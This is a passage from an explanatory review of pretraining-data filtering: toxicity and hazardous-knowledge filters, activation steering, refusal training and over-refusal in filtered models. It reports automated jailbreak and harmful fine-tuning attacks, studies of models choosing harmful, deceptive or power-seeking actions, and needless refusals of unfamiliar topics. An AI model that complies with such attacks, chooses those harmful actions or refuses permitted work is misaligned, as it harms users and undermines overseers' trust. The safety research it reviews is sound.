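*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also favours looser filters as compute grows, but its results leave the point at which filtering stops helping uncertain. It ranks documents by how well they match benchmark tasks and estimates what share to keep. For two pools of web text, the best share grows with compute C as C^0.14 and C^0.25, and the predicted shares at 10²³ operations are 10% and 30%. If both trends continued, keeping everything would become best at around 10³⁰ operations for the first pool and around 10²⁵ for the second.

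### Filters that remove a few per cent

Most of this does not apply to a filter for hazardous knowledge. The quality filters removed between 50% and 98% of the text, and the filtered models fell behind because they ran out of new text. A hazard filter that removes 5% of the corpus increases the number of passes over the data from two to 2.1, which makes almost no difference.

Quality filters and hazard filters also have different purposes. A quality filter removes text that its designers think will teach the model little, so there is no reason to keep using it once a larger model can learn from that text. A hazard filter removes text because the model would learn from it, so if unfiltered data gives a lower loss at 10³⁰ operations, some of that advantage may come from the virology that the developer wanted to keep out.

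The finding that large models can learn from text that looks worthless does carry over to hazard filtering. The benign documents a hazard filter removes by mistake are often better than such text, so a developer can't assume that removing them won't hurt a large model. Repeating the remaining text can make up for part of the loss. In the invented corpus of the previous section, the filter left 35 of the 50 billion tokens of neighbouring biology. The developer could restore the amount of biology in training by training on those 35 billion tokens 1.4 times, well short of the point where repetition stops helping much. This would not restore a topic that the filter had removed entirely.

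Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto explain their results with a simple model that can also be used to estimate this kind of damage. It treats a language model's answer as a vote among the training passages most similar to the question. In a small survey of Common Crawl, they found on average 2.67 documents that supported the correct answer to a college biology question and 0.17 that contradicted it, so about 94% of the votes would be correct. If a hazard filter removed 70% of the supporting documents, because they are technical, but only 10% of the contradicting ones, because they are casual and vague, the correct share would fall to 84%.

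If the filter removed 70% of both the supporting and the contradicting documents, the share of supporting documents would not change. Concluding that the filter does no harm in this case would be too optimistic, since a real model needs to see a fact several times to learn it. Still, before training, a developer can take a sample of benign biology questions, count the supporting and contradicting documents that the filter would remove for each, and look for questions where it would remove mostly supporting ones.

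## Whether removing toxic text makes a model harder to detoxify

The losses measured so far are losses of knowledge. Filtering out toxic language could also make a model worse at recognising abuse and make it harder for the developer to control whether the model produces it. This control matters because developers usually try to detoxify a model before release, which means making it less abusive by training it further or by intervening while it generates text. A filter that makes the pretrained model less abusive is of little use if an unfiltered model would be less abusive after both were detoxified.

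### Recognising abuse

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on several versions of C4. They started from a copy of the corpus without its usual word-list filter, scored every document with Perspective API, and removed those above a threshold. For one model they instead removed the least toxic documents. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of hateful and offensive language and tested whether it could recognise new ones. They also gave each model prompts likely to provoke abuse and used Perspective API to score how toxic its continuations were. The last three columns show the average percentage change from a model trained on the whole corpus.

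| Documents removed | Text kept | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |
| Score below 0.06 | 92.2% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |

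Stricter filters greatly reduced the models' toxic output but reduced their ability to recognize toxic text much less. The loss in recognition was mostly on hard cases. At the strictest setting, accuracy on Toxigen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%. On a set of examples written to fool classifiers, it fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. These losses remained even after the models were fine-tuned on the task being tested.

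The strictest filter removed 39% of the text, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that having less data may explain the worse question answering. Having less data is a poorer explanation for the worse recognition of toxic text, because recognition improved by 1.8% when they removed 54% of C4 with a quality filter. It also improved when they removed the least toxic documents.

Each model was pretrained only once, so the smaller changes are uncertain. The paper reports two sets of scores for the unfiltered C4 model, which have almost the same average but differ by up to 1.9 points on a single recognition test. A fall of 5.2% is well outside that range, but a fall of 0.7% may not reflect a real difference.

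Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should use pretraining to make models good at recognising toxicity, and rely on later methods to stop them producing it. Meta gave a similar reason for only lightly filtering Llama 2's pretraining data. But this advice depends on the later methods working at least as well on a model trained on more toxic text, which the experiments with C4 did not test.

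### Why a rare concept might be hard to suppress

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests that assumption. It proposes that a model trained on very little toxic text is harder to detoxify because of how neural networks represent concepts.

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the text expresses the concept. To detoxify a model by activation steering, a developer finds the direction for toxicity and shifts the activations the opposite way while the model writes.

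A network usually has more concepts to represent than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and some have to lie close together. Li and colleagues suspect that a rare concept's direction tends to lie close to that of a more common one. If toxicity is rare in the training data, steering the model away from it would then also steer the model away from something harmless and make its writing worse. With more toxic text in the training data, toxicity might get a more separate direction.

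They define the entanglement of a concept *i* as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over every other concept j

where v_i and v_j are directions of length 1, so that their product is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. The formula uses the absolute value because two concepts with exactly opposite directions are just as hard to change separately.

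For example, suppose a network has only two dimensions for three concepts. If the concepts' directions are evenly spread, with 60 degrees between neighbouring lines, each concept has an entanglement of 0.5. If toxicity and grief are instead only 20 degrees apart, their cosine is 0.94, so shifting the activations 10 units away from toxicity also shifts them 9.4 units away from grief. At 80 degrees, the same shift would move them only 1.7 units away from grief.

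Li and colleagues tested whether rarity causes entanglement by training tiny networks with four-dimensional activations. The training data were sequences of four symbols, generated by three rules that each cycled through the symbols in a different way. Each rule produced four distinct sequences, so each network had to fit twelve features into four dimensions. The researchers made one rule rarer than the others by varying amounts and trained ten networks at each setting.

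When the rule was very rare, its sequences were more entangled than the others. As the rule became more common, their entanglement fell sharply towards the others' level of about 0.8. Li and colleagues calculate that the average entanglement of twelve features in four dimensions could be as low as 0.43, so even when no rule was rare, the networks spaced the features much less widely than they could have.

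This supports the idea for a network with almost no spare capacity. Real language models have far more dimensions and concepts, and Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in theirs. They looked for signs that toxic training text gives a model a clearer representation of toxicity, then tested whether the model was easier to detoxify.

### Adding 4chan to clean web text

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained models with the same design as Olmo-1B, an open language model with about 1 billion parameters. Every model saw the same amount of C4 (roughly 20 billion tokens), which they treat as clean. They added text from the anonymous forum 4chan in steps of five percentage points, from 0% to 25%, and trained two models with different seeds on each mixture. The 4chan text came from a scrape of a single board, which *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes as notorious for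 racist, sexist and often obscene posts.

More 4chan text made the models better at recognising toxic statements, in line with the earlier results from C4. It had little effect on their general ability. When Li and colleagues compared models after the same number of training tokens, MMLU scores ranged from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20% 4chan text.

They also trained a simple classifier on the activations of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, to tell toxic Toxigen statements from harmless ones. On average, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. The number of heads with especially accurate classifiers rose more noticeably, which matters because steering uses only the best heads.

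Li and colleagues then steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 heads at three strengths. They also tried instructing the models to be respectful and avoid toxic content. They tested the models on 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished sentences that tend to draw out toxic continuations. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. Steering can damage a model's writing, so they also measured corpus loss on ordinary web text.

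| Training text | Detoxification | Toxicity, Toxigen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Corpus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Instruction | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
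| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without detoxification, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it became the less toxic of the two, scoring 16.3 on Toxigen compared with 36.3 for the clean model, at nearly the same corpus loss.

### Comparing models at equal loss

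With strong steering, the gap in toxicity looks even larger, at 2.6 for the 4chan model and 19.8 for the clean one. But strong steering also raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by only 0.28, which means the probability of a typical token of ordinary text fell by 46% and 24% respectively. A model that writes badly enough will produce little abuse, so part of the 4chan model's lower toxicity may just reflect worse writing.

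It is fairer to compare the models' toxicity when steering has brought both to the same corpus loss. The 4chan model with medium steering has a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model is less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 versus 19.8) but not on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 versus 13.3). Estimating the missing values by linear interpolation gives the following scores.

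| Corpus loss | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |

On Toxigen, the 4chan model has less than half the clean model's toxicity at every level of loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, its toxicity is only about four points lower with light steering, and almost the same as the clean model's with heavier steering. Li and colleagues trained their classifiers on Toxigen statements, which may be why steering works better on that kind of text. A developer who looked only at Toxigen would greatly overestimate the benefit of the toxic data.

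The result from the written instruction needs no such adjustment, because both models have a loss of 2.62. The 4chan model scored 3 points lower on Toxigen and 6 points lower on RealToxicityPrompts. The advantage is smaller than the one weak steering gave on Toxigen, but it appears on both tests and comes from a method anyone can use.

The results only partly fit the proposed mechanism. Weak steering damaged both models' writing equally, and stronger steering damaged the 4chan model's writing about twice as much as the other model's. If 4chan text had simply given toxicity a more separate direction, one might expect the same steering strength to do less damage to the 4chan model's writing. This comparison isn't decisive, because the same setting may not shift the two models' activations equally far.

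Recognition of toxic statements kept improving as the share of 4chan text rose to 25%, but toxicity after steering was lowest at 10% and then rose, though it stayed below the clean model's. Something besides a clearer representation of toxicity must affect how well steering works.

### Further training and attacks

Li and colleagues also tried two common kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate good responses, and preference training uses pairs of responses to teach it to favour the better one. They used general-purpose instruction and preference datasets rather than examples chosen to reduce toxicity.

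| Post-training | 4chan share | Toxicity, Toxigen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Corpus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Preference training | 20% | 29.3 | 16.0 | 2.75 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model was about two points less toxic than the clean model. After preference training, it was 11 points less toxic on Toxigen and 17 on RealToxicityPrompts, at nearly the same loss. Preference training lowered the 4chan model's Toxigen score from 49.5 to 27.5, but the clean model's only from 41.4 to 38.9.

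This may be the paper's most important finding for developers, since many of them use preference training and few rely on steering. It also doesn't require identifying a direction for toxicity. However, the result depends on the preference data, and a clean model might improve much more if its preference pairs contrasted abusive responses with polite ones.

The last experiment used an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests to the clean model and 82% of requests to the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates were 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model.

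This is weak evidence that toxic data makes a model more robust. With 200 requests, the difference is 15 successful attacks, or 7.5 percentage points, and an unpaired comparison would need a gap of almost 10 points to be statistically significant. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's writing much more, so some attacks may have failed only because the model could no longer write a usable answer.

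### From 4chan to an ordinary web corpus

Li and colleagues added extremely toxic text to a corpus that others had already cleaned. The toxic part of an ordinary web crawl is milder and much more varied, so a developer deciding whether to filter it faces a different choice. The clean model's score of 41.4 on Toxigen also shows that it had still learned something about toxicity.

How easily a developer can suppress toxicity could depend heavily on the source of the toxic training text. Posts on 4chan have their own slang, length and rhythm, so a model trained on them might partly represent toxicity as sounding like 4chan. The developer would then only have to steer the model away from that style. A model trained on abuse scattered through ordinary text in many styles might not learn a direction for toxicity that is as easy to steer away from.

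The toxic runs also had more training text, because the 4chan data was added to a fixed amount of C4. The extra text did not make the 4chan model better at predicting web pages (its loss was slightly higher), and MMLU scores were similar after equal numbers of tokens. But Li and colleagues did not compare steering or post-training results at equal token counts. A useful control would be a model trained on C4 and the same amount of text from a polite discussion forum. If that model were also easier to detoxify, the benefit would come from conversation in general rather than from abuse.

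Every toxicity score in these experiments comes from Perspective API, and human judges often disagreed with its scores in tests by Welbl and colleagues. Its errors don't necessarily favour the 4chan model, but the size of that model's advantage could well have been different if people had judged the output.

There is no reason to treat 10% as a target for other models. Li and colleagues tell developers to find their own figure by experiment, and call 25% exaggerated. In a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, 10% would be 2 trillion tokens of toxic text. A model might need a certain number of toxic examples rather than a fixed share, in which case even a filtered corpus of that size could contain enough. Experiments on models with 1 billion parameters, trained on about 20 billion tokens, can't show which it is.

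### Training only on the safest text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) came closer to the choice developers face by removing text from a web corpus. They scored documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, one on the raw data and another only on documents scored 0. Their definition of harm extends well beyond toxicity to include fraud, hacking, violence and privacy violations.

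Both models then received the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. After this, the models complied with almost no harmful requests. Maini and colleagues next fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but tend to make a model refuse less often, and tested them again. The model trained on raw data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one trained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%.

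Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that never sees unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The result fits that explanation, but keeping only the lowest-scoring documents also removes a lot of serious writing about unpleasant subjects and leaves less varied text to learn from, either of which could explain the result. The gap is also small. An unpaired comparison would need about 750 requests for a five-point difference to be statistically significant, and two training runs can differ by chance. Still, the stricter filter showed no sign of making refusals last longer.

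Largely the same group (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens for *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* One was trained only on safe text. For the others, the researchers added rewritten versions of harmful text and examples of refusals, either from the start or after 20% or 60% of training. Before any post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt in a harmful way.

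The experiment suggests that replacing harmful text with a safer version is better than removing it. It doesn't show that leaving the text in is better, because none of these models trained on the harmful text in its original form. Its other tests were less clear-cut. Under ordinary text generation, an automated attack worked about equally well on all the models, including the one trained only on safe text. But Sam and colleagues found that earlier exposure to the rewritten text made safe and harmful passages easier to tell apart using the model's activations, similar to what Li and colleagues found for toxicity.

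### Later tests with other kinds of text

Other researchers have since looked for a similar effect with text that is harmful in other ways. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, using a different kind of text for each, then gave all six the same post-training. One kind of text consisted of harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers.

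After supervised fine-tuning, the copy trained on harmful requests and critiques and the copy trained on ordinary web text refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training on general-purpose data then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the other, averaged over three runs. Lu and colleagues also found this advantage in a second model family, and when they replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems.

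This is independent evidence that models with nearly identical test scores can respond differently to later training because of differences in their pretraining data. It doesn't show that harmful text alone is useful, because the model also trained on the critiques, which explained what was wrong with the unsafe drafts. General writing about how AI systems ought to behave gave little or no protection, so the harmful examples may well have helped.

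The effect also depended on the text coming at the very end of pretraining. The advantage nearly vanished when the text amounted to only a few hundredths of a per cent of what the model had already trained on, so a developer of a large model would probably need far more than 500 million tokens of such text.

In the largest of the later experiments, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used models with 6.9 billion parameters to study text about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. They tested the models with questions that offered one acceptable action and one harmful one. The unfiltered model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding invented documents about misbehaving AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text, raised the rate to 51%. After identical post-training, however, the model with the added documents chose the harmful action less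 often than the unfiltered one.

Tice and colleagues connect this reversal to the findings of Li and colleagues, which have the same pattern of more bad behaviour before post-training and less after it. But other results from Tice and colleagues support filtering. Removing most discussion of AI from the corpus lowered the rate of harmful choices before post-training from 45% to 31%. In a study of inserting the bad examples late in training, some methods left the models worse even after post-training. They trained one model for each condition, so the reversal could also be partly due to chance.

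The late bad examples in this experiment seem to have done lasting harm, while those that Lu and colleagues used did some good. The models and tests differ in many ways, and so does the text. Lu and colleagues surrounded the unsafe answers with criticism, whereas the invented documents showed AI systems choosing the harmful action and explained why the systems had rejected the alternative. Whether bad examples help may depend on what a model learns from the text around them.

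A fine-tuning experiment offers similar evidence. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on toxic Reddit replies. For some versions, each training prompt also included an instruction to be mean or harassing. Four of the five instructions tested made the model less toxic when the instruction was later removed. The model may have learned to link the abuse to the instruction instead of treating it as the normal way to reply. This shows that context can limit the damage from toxic text, but it doesn't show that including the text is better than leaving it out.

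These experiments concern how models behave. Filtering out a body of knowledge may have different effects because, as Rathi and Radford argue, it is easier to distinguish a subject the model has never seen from familiar ones than to recognise ordinary words used abusively.

### Testing a particular filter

A developer could test a toxicity filter more directly than any of these experiments do by comparing two sets of models small enough to train several times. One set would train on the ordinary web corpus. The other would train on the same corpus after filtering, with the removed text replaced by benign text of similar kinds, such as polite forum posts.

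Both sets would then go through the developer's own post-training, ideally with preference data that includes abusive responses. People, as well as the classifier used for filtering, should judge at least a sample of the output. The developer would compare toxicity at equal corpus loss, and test separately how well each model recognises abuse.

The scores before detoxification also matter for open-weight models, because users can leave out the steering. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with toxic data scored 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts without steering, compared with 31.2 for the model trained on clean data.

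## Whether a model can refuse what it was never taught

People will still ask about dual-use virology after a developer filters it out of the pretraining data, and the developer will usually want the model to decline. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt or that a search tool retrieves, so refusal matters even for a model that knows nothing dangerous. Without such information, a model that tries to answer will probably make something up.

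A model may be unable to decline a request it doesn't recognise. Jeff Wu described an early version of this problem in *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), a blog post about racist text. Even if a developer removes such text, a user can still ask for an essay defending a racist thesis, and the model may write one by drawing on other essays and similar claims. Wu preferred to keep the text and then train the model to argue against it, much as a parent might teach a child about racism rather than shelter them from it. Rathi and Radford tested whether the same problem arises when a developer filters out a body of knowledge, using models they had trained with medical text filtered out.

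### Recognising medical text

Linear probes, which are simple classifiers, were first trained to separate medical tokens from other tokens using each model's activations. Each probe learned from about 2 million labelled tokens, using the layer that gave the best result. The probes were only slightly less accurate on the filtered models than on the unfiltered ones. Token filtering did more harm in the smallest models, but the gap closed as the models grew.

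This is a fairly easy test. A probe can classify many tokens correctly from vocabulary alone, since a word like "catheter" is medical almost wherever it appears. The labels also came from the method Rathi and Radford used to train their filter, so the probe was largely separating tokens the filter hides from tokens it keeps.

A successful probe also does not show that the model will act on the distinction. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned on 300 harmful coding requests with compliant answers. The models then complied with most harmful requests, yet probes on their later layers still scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one more than 97% of the time.

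### Training filtered models to refuse

Rathi and Radford then tried refusal training on their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models. They fine-tuned the models to answer common medical searches with a one-sentence refusal and to respond normally to everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, after removing its medical questions. They repeated the training with three seeds and tested the models on new prompts of both kinds.

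The model trained with token removal, which replaces medical words with a placeholder, refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model but refused everyday instructions no more often. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused everyday instructions almost as often as medical questions, so its refusals barely distinguished between the two.

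The paper shows the exact refusal rates only in a chart, but they can't exceed 100%. So if token removal doubled the rate, the unfiltered model refused at most about half of the medical questions, even though it had just been trained to refuse them. With more training, or in a larger model, the unfiltered model might have refused nearly all of them, leaving the filtered model little room to do better. The experiment therefore shows that token removal made refusal easier to learn, but not that an unfiltered model couldn't catch up.

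The document-filtered model's failure may depend on the form of the refusal. In another version of the experiment, the models learned to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence. Compared with no filter, token removal again did much better and masking did about as well. The document-filtered model was now only slightly behind on medical questions, and it rarely refused everyday instructions.

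### Why unfamiliar words are easy to refuse

Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model learns to separate text it was trained on from text it wasn't. The question "Can diabetic retinopathy be corrected?" contains a term that the token-removal model has rarely or never seen. During refusal training, the model only has to learn to refuse when a term is unfamiliar. An insult such as "people like you should go back where you came from" offers no such cue, even to a model that has never seen an insult. This could explain why filtering toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity, while filtering medical text did little to stop them recognising medicine.

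*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) provides independent evidence that models represent unfamiliarity internally. It identified features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models that activate on names familiar to the model, and others that activate on unfamiliar names, across several kinds of entity.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) shows how fine-tuning could turn that unfamiliarity into a refusal. A model answers unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar examples were answered during fine-tuning. In one test, the correct answers to familiar multiple-choice questions were spread evenly over A to D, but those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. The models' guesses on new unfamiliar questions followed the B-or-C pattern. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the unfamiliar examples were medical questions and the answers were all refusals, so refusing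 should become the filtered model's default for anything unfamiliar.

This account also helps to explain why the filters differed. Token removal hides most medical terms from the model, whereas masking leaves them in its input. A document filter misses scattered medical passages, from which the model can partly learn the subject. When asked about botulism, the document-filtered model correctly named contaminated food as a cause but wrongly added fungal toxins. Partial knowledge may make familiar text harder to distinguish from unfamiliar text. But the unfiltered model had far more medical knowledge and still learned the rule better than the document-filtered one, so something else must also be involved.

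### Distinctions inside the removed field

A model that refuses questions about a subject because the subject is unfamiliar should be poor at distinguishing parts of that subject. Rathi and Radford tested this on neurology and infectious-disease papers from medRxiv, an archive of medical research. Probes on token-filtered models distinguished either kind of paper from non-medical text about as well as probes on the unfiltered model did, but they were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Document filtering did not cause this problem. Rathi and Radford ran the test only on models with 61 million parameters. The gap might shrink in larger models, as it did in their earlier probing test.

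Suppose a developer removes all virology from the pretraining data, then wants the model to summarise vaccine papers that a user uploads but decline to help make a virus more transmissible. To follow this rule, the model must distinguish between requests within virology. If it can tell only that the topic is unfamiliar, it may refuse both.

*Mark, Don't Erase* offers more direct evidence that such distinctions depend on knowledge, although its models were pretrained on unfiltered data. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse questions about hazardous biology. They gave another version the same refusal training but also trained it to give the hazardous answers, only after a special marker that is absent in normal use. The table shows how the models responded to open-ended versions of questions from WMDP-Bio and MMLU's virology section, with one run per method.

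| Training | WMDP-Bio refused | Virology refused | Virology answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.5% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Refusals only | 94.7% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| Refusals and marked answers | 87.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| Unlearning | 0.4% | 0.0% | 24.7% |

Adding the marked answers prevented more than a third of the virology refusals and lowered the refusal rate on WMDP-Bio by only 7 points. In a separate multiple-choice experiment, the researchers varied the share of the marked answers that were correct from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Training on wrong answers could harm a model in other ways, so knowledge may not fully explain this correlation. Still, a model might need very little knowledge to recognise a field, and considerably more to tell which questions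 within it to refuse.

### Facts and dispositions under attack

O'Brien and colleagues also separate facts from dispositions, but they ask whether an attacker can restore what a filter removed. The attacker has to supply any missing facts, but a model might learn to be abusive, or to comply with harmful requests, from a few examples.

To test this idea, they attacked two instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. One attack fine-tuned the models on 3,900 harmful exchanges for about 1,200 steps. Another, few-shot prompting, put examples of harmful requests and compliant answers into the prompt. GPT-4o then graded the models' responses to 250 new harmful requests on whether they complied and how useful they would be.

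O'Brien and colleagues also tested versions of both models with added safeguards. On average, the filtered versions resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered ones and were much more vulnerable to few-shot prompting. By contrast, the models O'Brien and colleagues had trained without dual-use biology resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on that subject.

The contrast fits their hypothesis, but the two sets of models differ in size as well as in what the filter removed, and O'Brien and colleagues caution against extending the result to large models. The biology tests check whether the model's answer is right, while the jailbreak test partly checks whether the model attempts an answer. A model trained without hazardous biology text might answer the question but get it wrong. O'Brien and colleagues also did not instruction-tune their 6.9-billion-parameter models, so the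 results can't show whether those models could learn to refuse.

Producing harmful text and recognising it may also depend on different parts of a model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment that removed weights involved in writing harmful responses. The models then produced far fewer of these responses but could still largely detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. But the models had already had ordinary pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether a model pretrained on filtered text would learn to recognise harm.

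### Made-up answers and needless refusals

A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question and doesn't refuse tends to make up an answer. When asked about diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes, Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model described a rare genetic condition of the pancreas that affects about 1 in 1,000 people. The unfiltered model correctly named laser surgery and injections as treatments.

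According to the paper's text, the token-filtered model answered medical questions fluently about a quarter as often as the unfiltered model and correctly about a tenth as often. A chart caption gives these figures as a third and as little as a twentieth. If nearly all the correct answers were fluent, the share of fluent answers that were correct fell to between 15% and 40% of the unfiltered model's share. A reader who judges an answer by how well it is written would then be misled more often. This matters most in neighbouring fields, where a student might ask a harmless question about immunology and get a plausible but wrong answer.

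A wrong answer about a weapon can still contain useful information. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, the unlearned model got 91% of the open-ended WMDP-Bio questions wrong, and in 14% of its responses at least one of three language-model judges found procedures, quantities or other usable details. Unlearning often leaves much of the knowledge in the weights, so a filtered model's wrong answers would probably contain less usable detail.

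Refusal training can reduce invented answers, but it may also cause needless refusals. If the model refuses unfamiliar topics, it could decline to discuss an obscure crop disease or a little-known language. Alpaca's everyday instructions are a poor test for such refusals, and for refusals of harmless biology questions.

A developer could test the filtered and unfiltered models on UnknownBench, which *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses to study refusals. Each of its three sets has more than 4,000 questions and pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about made-up concepts. The developer could then compare how often each model refuses answerable questions, which is over-refusal, and how often it answers unanswerable ones, which usually means inventing something.

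*BioRefusalAudit* (2026) provides a useful design for testing neighbouring fields, with 23 benign biology prompts, 30 dual-use ones and 22 close to hazardous topics. It would need many more prompts to detect a modest rate of unnecessary refusal. Even if a model refused none of the 23 benign prompts, its true refusal rate on such questions could be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence.

### What would count against this account

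Dangerous requests may lack the distinctive vocabulary of medical questions. "How could one person make a whole office ill?" contains no technical terms, so a model that relies on unfamiliar words would have no cue to refuse. If models filtered for hazardous knowledge refused technical questions but accepted plainly worded ones, the medical result would be a poor predictor of how filtered models respond to hazardous requests.

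Models may also learn from pretraining to refuse questions on some subjects, though probably not on colds. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that models with no chat training refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. If a filter for weapons knowledge also removed the text that teaches this behaviour, the filtered model would start refusal training at a disadvantage that the medical models did not have. Chen and colleagues filtered out real weapons-related text, but their published results measure what the models knew, not what they refused.

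A larger model could also partly learn the removed subject from documents the filter missed, as the document-filtered medical model seems to have done. Rathi and Radford tried refusal training at only one model size, so their results don't show how its effect changes with scale. If the advantage of token removal shrank or reversed in larger models, that would be strong evidence against relying on unfamiliarity.

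Part of this would be fairly easy to check, because O'Brien and colleagues have published their models. Someone could give the filtered and unfiltered versions the same instruction tuning and refusal training, then compare their refusals on hazardous questions, plainly worded requests and ordinary biology. The training data need not include any hazardous answers. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) used a language model to write questions from biomedical text, aiming for about 10,000, and paired them with ten stock refusals.

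## Removing the same knowledge at lower cost

Deleting documents is the simplest way to keep a model from learning what is in them. A developer can instead replace them with benign text, rewrite them, confine the knowledge in them to weights the developer can later delete, or train the model against them. A developer who accepts the loss in the public model can still give specialists a version that has the knowledge.

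### Filling the gap with text from the same field

The easiest remedy is to replace the deleted virology papers with benign biology text. The model then still trains on the usual amount of scientific prose and on many of the same basic facts, because papers on plant viruses or the immune system also explain receptors and cell entry.

The developer may already have suitable replacement text. O'Brien and colleagues used documents that their word list had flagged but their classifier had cleared. These made up about 4.4% of the mid-training collection, slightly less than the text they had to replace. If the researchers used only that collection, each cleared document appeared in training slightly more than twice on average.

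Much of the deleted text is easy to replace because it was never hazardous. Shilov and colleagues note that when this classifier catches 98% of the target text, only 44% of what it flags is target text. Other benign biology text should make up for the loss of most of the remaining 56%.

The evidence that replacement works is thin, because O'Brien gave no figures for it and the published models differ in more than their replacement text. The model given documents flagged by the word list as replacements did no better than the strictly filtered model on the cleaned WMDP-Bio questions, and only slightly better with the answer options hidden. These scores suggest that the replacements brought back little if any of the target knowledge, even though flagged documents are more likely than most to contain some of it.

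Replacement fails for any topic that appears mainly in the deleted documents. Suppose a filter removes nearly everything about the viral vectors that gene therapy depends on. Extra text on plant cells could bring the college biology score back to normal, but the model would still do poorly on questions about gene therapy. A developer who checked only the biology score would think the problem was solved.

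### Rewriting, refusals and tags

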